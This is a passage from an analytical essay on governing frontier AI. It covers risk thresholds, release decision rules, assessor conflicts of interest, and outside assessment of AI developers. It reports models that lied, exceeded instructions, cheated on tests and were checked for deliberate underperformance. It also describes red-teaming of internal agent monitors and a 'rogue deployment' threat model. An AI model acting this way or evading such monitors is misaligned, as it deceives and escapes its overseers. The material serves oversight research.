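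Suppose criminal gangs attack hospitals 500 times a year and succeed in 2 percent of attempts, or ten times. A regulator will tolerate at most five more successes a year because of AI. If the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate can rise to 3 percent, so the capability threshold should catch any model that would raise it further. But a model may also make attacks cheaper. If the gangs then try 1,000 times a year, they will succeed 20 times even if the success rate stays at 2 percent, and that is twice the permitted increase. A test that measured only the success rate would miss this, and the error would come from how the threshold translated capability into harm.

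Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set risk thresholds anyway. A company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a larger risk is fine. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently and switch to better safeguards if they appear. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a firm limit gives a company a reason to produce artificially low ones. They would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

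They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of protection should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The people who might die in an epidemic did not choose the developer's executives and mostly can't remove them, whereas a regulator acts under laws that voters can change and courts can enforce. A regulator wouldn't necessarily estimate the risk better, since the developer knows far more about the model. The regulator could set the threshold and leave others to estimate whether a model exceeds it, as long as somebody checks their work.

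Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that developers, governments, academics and civil society deliberate about thresholds together. Their own first draft, in November 2024, covered dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. They extended it to harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, partly in response to a workshop and written comments.

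Raman and colleagues also ask for safety margins, because estimates for rare catastrophes may give a broad range instead of a single figure. If the limit is 0.1 percent a year and the estimates run from 0.01 to 1 percent, a developer meets the limit using the lowest estimate but exceeds it tenfold using the highest. A threshold therefore has to specify which part of the range must fall below it. They prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and erring on the side of safety.

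AI companies have only partly adopted risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capability. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither bar is a risk threshold, because neither includes a maximum probability of the harm. The governance framework requires residual risk to stay "within acceptable levels" but gives no figure for those levels. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

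### One test result under three rules

A developer with a precise threshold still has to decide what to do when a test can't show which side of it a model is on. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it raises novices' success at breaking into a test network by 20 percentage points or more. It gives the model to 20 novices and withholds it from another 20. Eight of the novices with the model succeed, compared with five of those without it. The estimated rise is 15 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 44.

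In an example with invented figures, the assessors put the chance that the model is dangerous at one in three. Compared with holding the model back, a general release would bring $300 million in benefits, but would cause $1.2 billion in harm if the model is dangerous. A release to vetted customers would bring $120 million in benefits, but would cause $90 million in harm if the model is dangerous.

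| Decision rule | How it applies to the trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless tests show danger | The interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown any increase | General release |
| Hold unless tests rule danger out | The interval includes increases above 20 points | No release yet |
| Weigh expected harm against benefit | General release: 300 − 400 = −$100 million. Limited release: 120 − 30 = +$90 million | Release to vetted customers |

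The same 40 people and the same 13 break-ins lead to three different decisions. A report that gave only the test result would omit the most consequential choice.

The rules also give developers different incentives about trial size. If a model raises the success rate by 20 points, from 25 to 45 percent, a trial this small would detect an increase only about a quarter of the time at best. A trial with 200 people in each group would almost always detect it. A developer that may release a model unless tests show danger therefore benefits from small trials. If the developer must instead hold the model until tests rule danger out, a small trial would fail to clear a completely harmless model about 70 percent of the time, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one.

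Ordinary statistical practice favours release because it starts by assuming no effect. The National Research Council noted that this assumption puts a greater burden of proof on people who want to restrict an activity than on people who want to pursue it. But a rule that favours holding back also harms people. For a patient with no other treatment, the harm from delay could exceed the harm from a bad drug. The US Food and Drug Administration had long been cautious about trials of drugs that had not gone through extensive animal tests. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors argued for faster access. The agency resisted at first, then created quicker procedures for some situations.

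Weighing harm against benefit accounts for both kinds of error, but the answer depends on the inputs. In the example, general release becomes the better option if the chance of danger falls below about 16 percent, or if the developer counts only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because other people would bear the rest. The fairness of the result therefore depends on who chooses the inputs, which is one more reason for someone other than the developer to set the limit.

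OpenAI used different rules for two decisions about GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it tightened controls without waiting for proof of danger, but for the September release it relied on its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. That judgement required someone to decide how much remaining risk was tolerable.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a clearer refusal on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, for long tasks with little human help. Besides the dishonesty and overreach already described, tests found that the model relied on external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

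GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that it gave up less readily on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within bounds. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Testers can count how often a model finishes a hard task and how often it exceeds its instructions, but they can't calculate how many unauthorized actions to accept in exchange for more persistence.

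The case also shows a limit of capability thresholds. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite placing it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The Preparedness Framework treats lying to a user as evidence that a model fails to follow instructions, but it sets no limit on how often a model may lie. Jain's "bar" therefore rested on judgement, and outsiders can't use the framework to check whether OpenAI applies the same bar next time.

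The decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles doubt, because the model showed more deception in tests than its predecessor. A developer that released models unless tests showed danger might have stopped this one too.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for it. This objection is equally strong whether or not OpenAI chose well, because the executives who held the model back could have released it on the same results, and they can change their standard for the next one. But a public body could have taken over the decision only if it had seen the tests in time and had the power to act on them.

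### Anthropic's pause commitment

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep to its own standard. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The change affects only the decision about whether to proceed, because a model with inadequate safeguards is just as dangerous when a rival is close behind. Anthropic's assessors can still report the danger, and the executives can say openly that they are going ahead because of competition. Assessments might even become franker, since everyone who wants the work to continue has a reason to pressure the assessors when a finding automatically stops it. But a finding protects people less if it no longer triggers a pause.

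How much a pause by one developer reduces risk depends on the type of harm. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the danger is that a model escapes control, and the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. A pause by one developer cuts it to 10 percent. If the danger is that a terrorist group uses whichever model is available, the chance may be 10 percent with or without the pause, because the group can switch models. The argument that pausing is pointless if competitors continue is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, and a policy that treats the two alike gives up some pauses that would have reduced risk. A defender of the argument could answer that a careful company has to stay near the frontier to influence others, but that benefit is hard to measure, and the company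 claiming it also profits from staying there.

OpenAI has had a narrower exception since 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, and the announcement would let outsiders object. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak if the rival keeps lowering its own standards.

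Common limits would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being cautious. With that aim, OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that leading developers adopt shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, RBC-Ukraine reported. OpenAI suggested that developers first show they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would address the problem behind Anthropic's change, provided the less cautious companies also took part. The thresholds only cover what models can do, so the participants would also need to agree on how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

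## When the assessor gains from the answer

A threshold protects people only if somebody reports honestly when a model has crossed it, and for most frontier models that person works for the developer. A developer that assesses its own model is making a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment comes from a contractor working for the developer, and a third-party assessment from a body that is neither. Many writers use "third-party" more loosely, for any outside assessor, including one that the assessed company hires and pays. The label is therefore a poor guide to how free the assessor was. Five questions are more informative:

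- Who pays for the work, and does the amount depend on the result?
- Who chooses the assessor, and who can dismiss it?
- Who owns or governs the assessor?
- What other business does the assessor do with the developer, or hope to do?
- Who controls the text of the report?

An assessor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a nonprofit might take no money from a developer but still let the developer edit its report.

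### The argument for outsiders

People who want outsiders to assess frontier models usually reason roughly like this:

1. A developer gains from releasing its model.
2. An interest of that kind shifts what assessors find, or what they write.
3. Outsiders don't have the interest.
4. So outsiders should assess the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal by authors from more than 20 organizations, makes a version of this argument when it objects to companies "checking their own homework".

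Developers gain from releasing a model, but they can also lose from it. A dangerous model may bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a developer has good reason to find out for itself how dangerous its model is. It has less reason to publish what it learns, because a bad finding can reduce its sales even after it has dealt with the danger. The conflict of interest therefore probably distorts system cards more than the internal memos behind them, although executives who hope for a particular answer can also fool themselves.

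Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because an outsider with no stake in the answer may know too little to find it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that assessors' interests shift their findings comes from outside AI, from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

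Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

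Repeat measurements showed that 29 percent of audits under the old rules falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the reported values were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably skipped measurements altogether.

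The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms signing up while dishonest ones stayed away. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the plant no longer chose and paid them.

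Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can keep picking lenient ones. If an authority assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to do the work. If the fee is higher but nobody repeats the measurements, auditors can still take bribes. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when this began, but the researchers did not randomize that change.

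Both groups of plants had outside auditors, so the experiment compares two ways of hiring outsiders and does not directly test whether outsiders do better than a company assessing itself. It supports the second premise but counts against the third, because the auditors who filed false reports were outsiders.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medical research offers a closer parallel to a company testing its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independently funded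 studies reported favourable results, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

On standard checks of method, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to groups and following them up, and better at keeping people unaware of who was getting which treatment. But these checks can miss bias introduced before a trial starts, for example when a sponsor chooses to compare its drug with a weak competitor. Similarly, an AI developer can choose a test that its model is likely to pass and then run it impeccably.

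In sponsored studies, the conclusions also agreed with the results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). Readers of a system card should therefore compare its summary with its tables.

Some of the gap in these figures may not come from bias, because companies may sponsor trials of products they already have reason to think will work. The Cochrane review concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks miss, but rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The evidence on harms was very weak. Only four papers covered them, and the ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. This makes the review less useful for frontier AI, where assessments before release are mostly about harm.

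### What carries over to AI

As in Gujarat's old audit market, the client for an AI assessment chooses the assessor and may hire it again, and a client that wants good news finds a lenient assessor more attractive. A developer also has a reason to prefer a finding just below a capability threshold, as a plant in Gujarat preferred a reading just below the limit.

Pollution readings are easier to check than AI test results, however. Two teams with the same instruments can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings. Two competent teams testing the same AI model may get very different results because one gave it better tools or tried harder to draw out its abilities, so a discrepancy between their results would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the sample in the first year, many more than the number of organizations that can test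 a frontier model for, say, biological risk. Its regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity, whereas an AI developer may face no penalty after an unfavourable report. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Together, the two bodies of evidence make it likely that a developer's interest in the result pushes its published findings towards reassurance. They don't show how large this effect is, so it would be a mistake to discount a system card's findings by 29 percent, or by any other figure taken from studies of industrial emissions or drugs.

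### The developers' case

Developers can admit to a conflict of interest and still argue that they are best placed to assess their own models. They know what data went into a model, which odd behaviours appeared during training, and which tests their staff tried and abandoned. They usually have more computing power for testing than any outsider. They can also act on a bad result at once by pausing a run or changing the training, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to act. If a model causes a disaster, its developer faces lawsuits and angry customers, while an outside evaluator that wrongly cleared the model mainly suffers damage to its reputation.

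They can also point to cases in which a developer's self-assessment produced an unwelcome finding and the developer reported it, as OpenAI did with both of its Astra models. Nobody can tell from these cases how often developers withhold such findings, because the public learns of withheld findings only through leaks.

Knowledge and speed are good reasons for developers to test their own models, but not reasons to stop others from checking the results. If developers paid in full for their mistakes, liability might make outside checks unnecessary, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion, and an accident would destroy a company worth $500 billion. The release is a bad bet for the owners if the chance of the accident is above 0.4 percent. If the accident would do $5 trillion of harm and the owners had to pay for all of it, the threshold would be 0.04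 percent. Between those two probabilities, the owners can expect to gain from releasing a model even though its expected harm exceeds their profit. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes. Fines do little to close this gap, since California's law caps them at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called "trust but verify", in which policymakers would build on what the industry knows while making sure that someone independently verifies its safety claims. This division of labour seems right to me. The developer does most of the testing because it can test more and sooner, and outsiders check enough of the work to make a false report risky.

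### What outsiders have to gain

Evaluators have interests too. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator depends heavily on each one. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants, and a team with a full load would have lost about 7 percent of its work by losing one. An evaluator that works with four developers loses a quarter of its subject matter if one shuts it out. Even an evaluator that takes no money can feel that pressure, because it has little to evaluate without access to new models.

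Staff also move between evaluators and developers. A tester who hopes to work at a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left may go easy on former colleagues or hold a grudge against them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The field is small enough that their coauthors include people from METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and Transluce, all of which study or test AI systems. Some of these organizations could expect more work if auditing became standard. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the proposal, but it is the kind that Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to disclose.

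Donations can free an evaluator from relying on developers' money but also make it dependent on donors. If a few donors support most of the evaluators, losing their confidence could be as serious as losing access to models. Donors who worry about AI may also reward alarming results, so an outside evaluator's interests can bias its findings toward danger as well as toward safety. If either bias is so strong that the evaluator always reaches the same conclusion, its findings are useless.

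Commercial ties are easier to see. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture in 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. By the definitions above, this is closer to second-party than third-party assessment.

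| | Gujarat auditor, old rules | Accenture at Anthropic | METR on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant | Anthropic | Nobody: METR worked under an unpaid agreement |
| Who chooses | The plant | Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement |
| Who owns the assessor | Private owners | Accenture's shareholders | No owners: METR is a nonprofit |
| Other dealings | Repeat audits, for up to three years in a row | A joint business group | An investigation of Anthropic's security incidents |
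| Who controls the text | The auditor, in a fixed format | Reporting standards not yet settled | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final version |

Accenture's business with Anthropic goes beyond the assessment. It presumably earns more from the joint group when Anthropic's models sell well, and a damaging report could hurt those sales. This weakens the argument that Accenture can risk offending one client because it is very large and has many others. Research on credit ratings suggests that this kind of tie matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

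A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. This rule would also exclude some of the signatories' larger competitors, but their argument is sound regardless. Anthropic publicly disclosed both of its relationships with Accenture and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, so Accenture may not remain its only embedded evaluator.

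### What developers promise in writing

Developers' safety frameworks contain few firm commitments to outside checks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for the highest standard. The median overall score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. The criteria that concern outsiders produced these results:

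| Commitment | Highest score | Companies at 0%, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Involve external auditors | 90% (G42) | 1 |
| Have outsiders validate risk models | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) | 5 |
| Have outsiders repeat capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 5 |
| Have outsiders vet the design of capability tests | 25% (G42, Magic) | 6 |
| Have outsiders verify that security is sufficient | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 7 |
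| Have outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | 25% (OpenAI, G42) | 9 |
| Leave outsiders' findings alone | 0% | 12 |

High scores for external auditors can reflect narrow commitments. Anthropic scored 75 percent for promising a review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether it had reached the right conclusions about risk. Scores on the substance of an assessment were much lower, and none of the twelve companies committed to letting outsiders report independently and without suppression.

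Companies can also weaken their commitments. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted teams unredacted versions of its publications.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. They did the research at SaferAI, which had helped G42, an Emirati technology company, write the framework that got the top score for external auditors. They disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its 90 percent. Few assessors of AI models could disclose their evidence so fully, because much of it is confidential.

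### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and developers and evaluators could adopt it immediately. An assessor would list its funders, its other dealings with the developer, and any staff who recently moved between the two. Disclosure helps researchers find bias across many reports. Cochrane, for example, could compare sponsored studies with others only because it could find out who had paid for them. Disclosure is less useful to someone reading a single report, who learns that a conflict exists but not how much to adjust for it.

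In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the assessors. No developer could then punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. But if developers still chose their assessors, they could reward lenient ones with another contract. Someone outside the industry would also need to appoint the fund's managers, or the assessors would depend on the developers as a group instead of on a single developer.

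If a neutral body assigned the assessors, developers could no longer shop for favourable ones. Such assignment was central to the Gujarat package and is probably the hardest part to copy. If only four organizations can run a certain test and two of them do business with the developer, only two are left to draw from. Developers would also object to admitting an assessor they had not chosen, especially one that works for their competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. These would be easier to introduce but would leave the choice of auditor with the company.

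They also propose accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it. In Gujarat, auditors already needed certification and could lose it for false reports, yet 29 percent of their audits were false because hardly anyone checked the work. This suggests that an accrediting body would need to repeat some of the tests itself, as well as inspecting the auditors' qualifications.

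Using several assessors at once can discourage each from slanting its findings. An assessor that does so risks embarrassment if another reports more accurately, provided that the developer can't choose which report to release. Assessors who share funders, methods and former employers may all slant their findings the same way, so the second assessor should come from a different part of the field, perhaps a government laboratory or a university group.

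A full second assessment is expensive, but random spot checks, as in Gujarat, cost much less. Suppose a developer misreports k of its test results, and an outsider repeats each test with a probability of 20 percent. The chance that the outsider repeats at least one of the misreported tests is:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

If an outsider repeats a random fifth of a developer's tests, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 20 percent when there is one, 67 percent when there are five and 89 percent when there are ten. Spot checks would therefore deter a developer much more from systematically shading results than from hiding one crucial result. An outsider should repeat all of the few tests on which a release decision depends.

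Spot checks also can't detect the bias that Cochrane's reviewers found hardest to see, because repeating a badly chosen test gives the same misleading result. The outsider would need some tests of its own that the developer had not seen in advance. On present evidence, the most promising arrangement is for developers to keep testing their models and for a pool to pay outsiders who have no other significant business with the developers and who choose part of what they test. Random assignment could follow once there are enough competent evaluators to make it worthwhile.

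## What outside assessors may see and publish

Even an assessor with no stake in the answer can report only what the developer lets it see and publish. Outside assessors mainly test a model through an interface, review the developer's written argument that the risk is acceptable, or work inside the company (embedded assessment).

| Form | What the assessor sees | What it can establish | What it takes on trust |
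|---|---|---|---|
| Interface testing | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | That the model can do something, or did it in a test | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Review of a risk argument | The developer's report and the supporting material it shares | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Embedded assessment | Some internal systems, records and staff | Whether safeguards work in practice as the developer describes them | Everything outside the agreed access |

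### Testing through an interface

Most outside assessment so far has been interface testing, in which the developer gives the assessor remote access to a version of the model, often before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model's tendency towards deception and sabotage with that of earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

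When a model fails a dangerous task, the assessor has to rule out weak testing and deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model can't do it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two ways it tried to do this for GPT-5. An automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught it cheating many times. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

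Tests like these reveal little about the danger a model poses inside the company. Suppose a model attacks its test environment once in 100 trials. How much that matters depends on how often staff run the model, what it can reach and whether anyone reads the alerts. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the testers would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and that the real systems change constantly.

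### Reviewing the developer's argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. By November 2026, METR had reviewed four more of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them.

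Its sharpest published disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

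METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey and the argument built on it:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 0.1 percent.
- Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.
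- The survey's title and introduction told employees that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out. The key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field without arguing for it.
- It looked only for full automation. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up dangerously.

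METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

This is worrying despite the agreement, because the months of public use that reassured METR could not have informed the decision to release the model. A characterization written before release needs good enough evidence from the developer, and METR judged that this evidence fell short.

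The review prompted corrections. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then published two versions of its review, so readers can see what the review changed. One covers the report as it stood, and the other allows for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, including a correction about the missing answer.

Anthropic could also veto publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but even a rarely used veto can distort the record. If assessors complete ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and developers block two of those four, the public sees two unfavourable reviews out of eight, or 25 percent instead of 40. METR was at least free to say throughout that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

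METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report covered misalignment and automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review of the misalignment section questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR could check the public report's account of automated research only by comparing it with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

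A developer that writes its own risk report chooses what the report argues, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was written by METR using material from four developers. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. The developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR asked what an unreleased model could get away with, including whether it could start a "rogue deployment", in which it runs without the company's permission.

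METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases, so it can cover models that customers never use. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers decided which non-public information could go into the public report.

### The first stays inside a company

Charnock and colleagues define embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents like that of its own employees, usually on site. Similar inspections are routine in banking, nuclear power and meat production. The paper poses seven design questions that a developer and an assessor need to settle:

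1. Which systems and practices may the assessor examine?
2. Will it gather information from the systems themselves, from staff, from documents, or from all three?
3. Does the assessment have a fixed or flexible length, or does it run continuously?
4. Does it happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced?
5. What terms govern access, security, independence and legal protection?
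6. Does the public get a detailed report, a summary, a statement that a review took place, or nothing?
7. Who hears about serious concerns: nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body?

The first engagement of this kind took place at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR researcher spent three weeks acting as a misbehaving model to test some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors.

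According to 4o4 AI's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and that some had since been patched. Anthropic received the full 26-page red-teaming report, while only some METR staff received a redacted copy.

Charnock and colleagues count the investigation of the Hugging Face incident as the next engagement. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed two days and then invited them back twice. When the investigators found gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, they asked for a more complete set. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure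 data.

There was also far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Assessors who use AI agents to investigate a model therefore also have to check the agents' work.

In another exercise that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the company's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The exercise became public only on 22 October. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several new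 vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers were not allowed to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw in a monitor is easy to defend, because anyone trying to evade the monitor could use the details. That argument is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw. It also doesn't explain why the assessors could not disclose publicly that OpenAI had removed something.

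### Eleven weeks of data on Anthropic's progress

METR's longest stay of 2026 was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities sooner than the developer has planned for. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, reviewed test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

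METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 from the company's index of test scores because it could include unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but without data on the unreleased models, an outsider could not have checked whether they changed the estimate.

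Other evidence from the stay included informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. An assessment that ended a few weeks earlier might have reached a different conclusion.

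Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR conceded that its report is therefore not transparent about its evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

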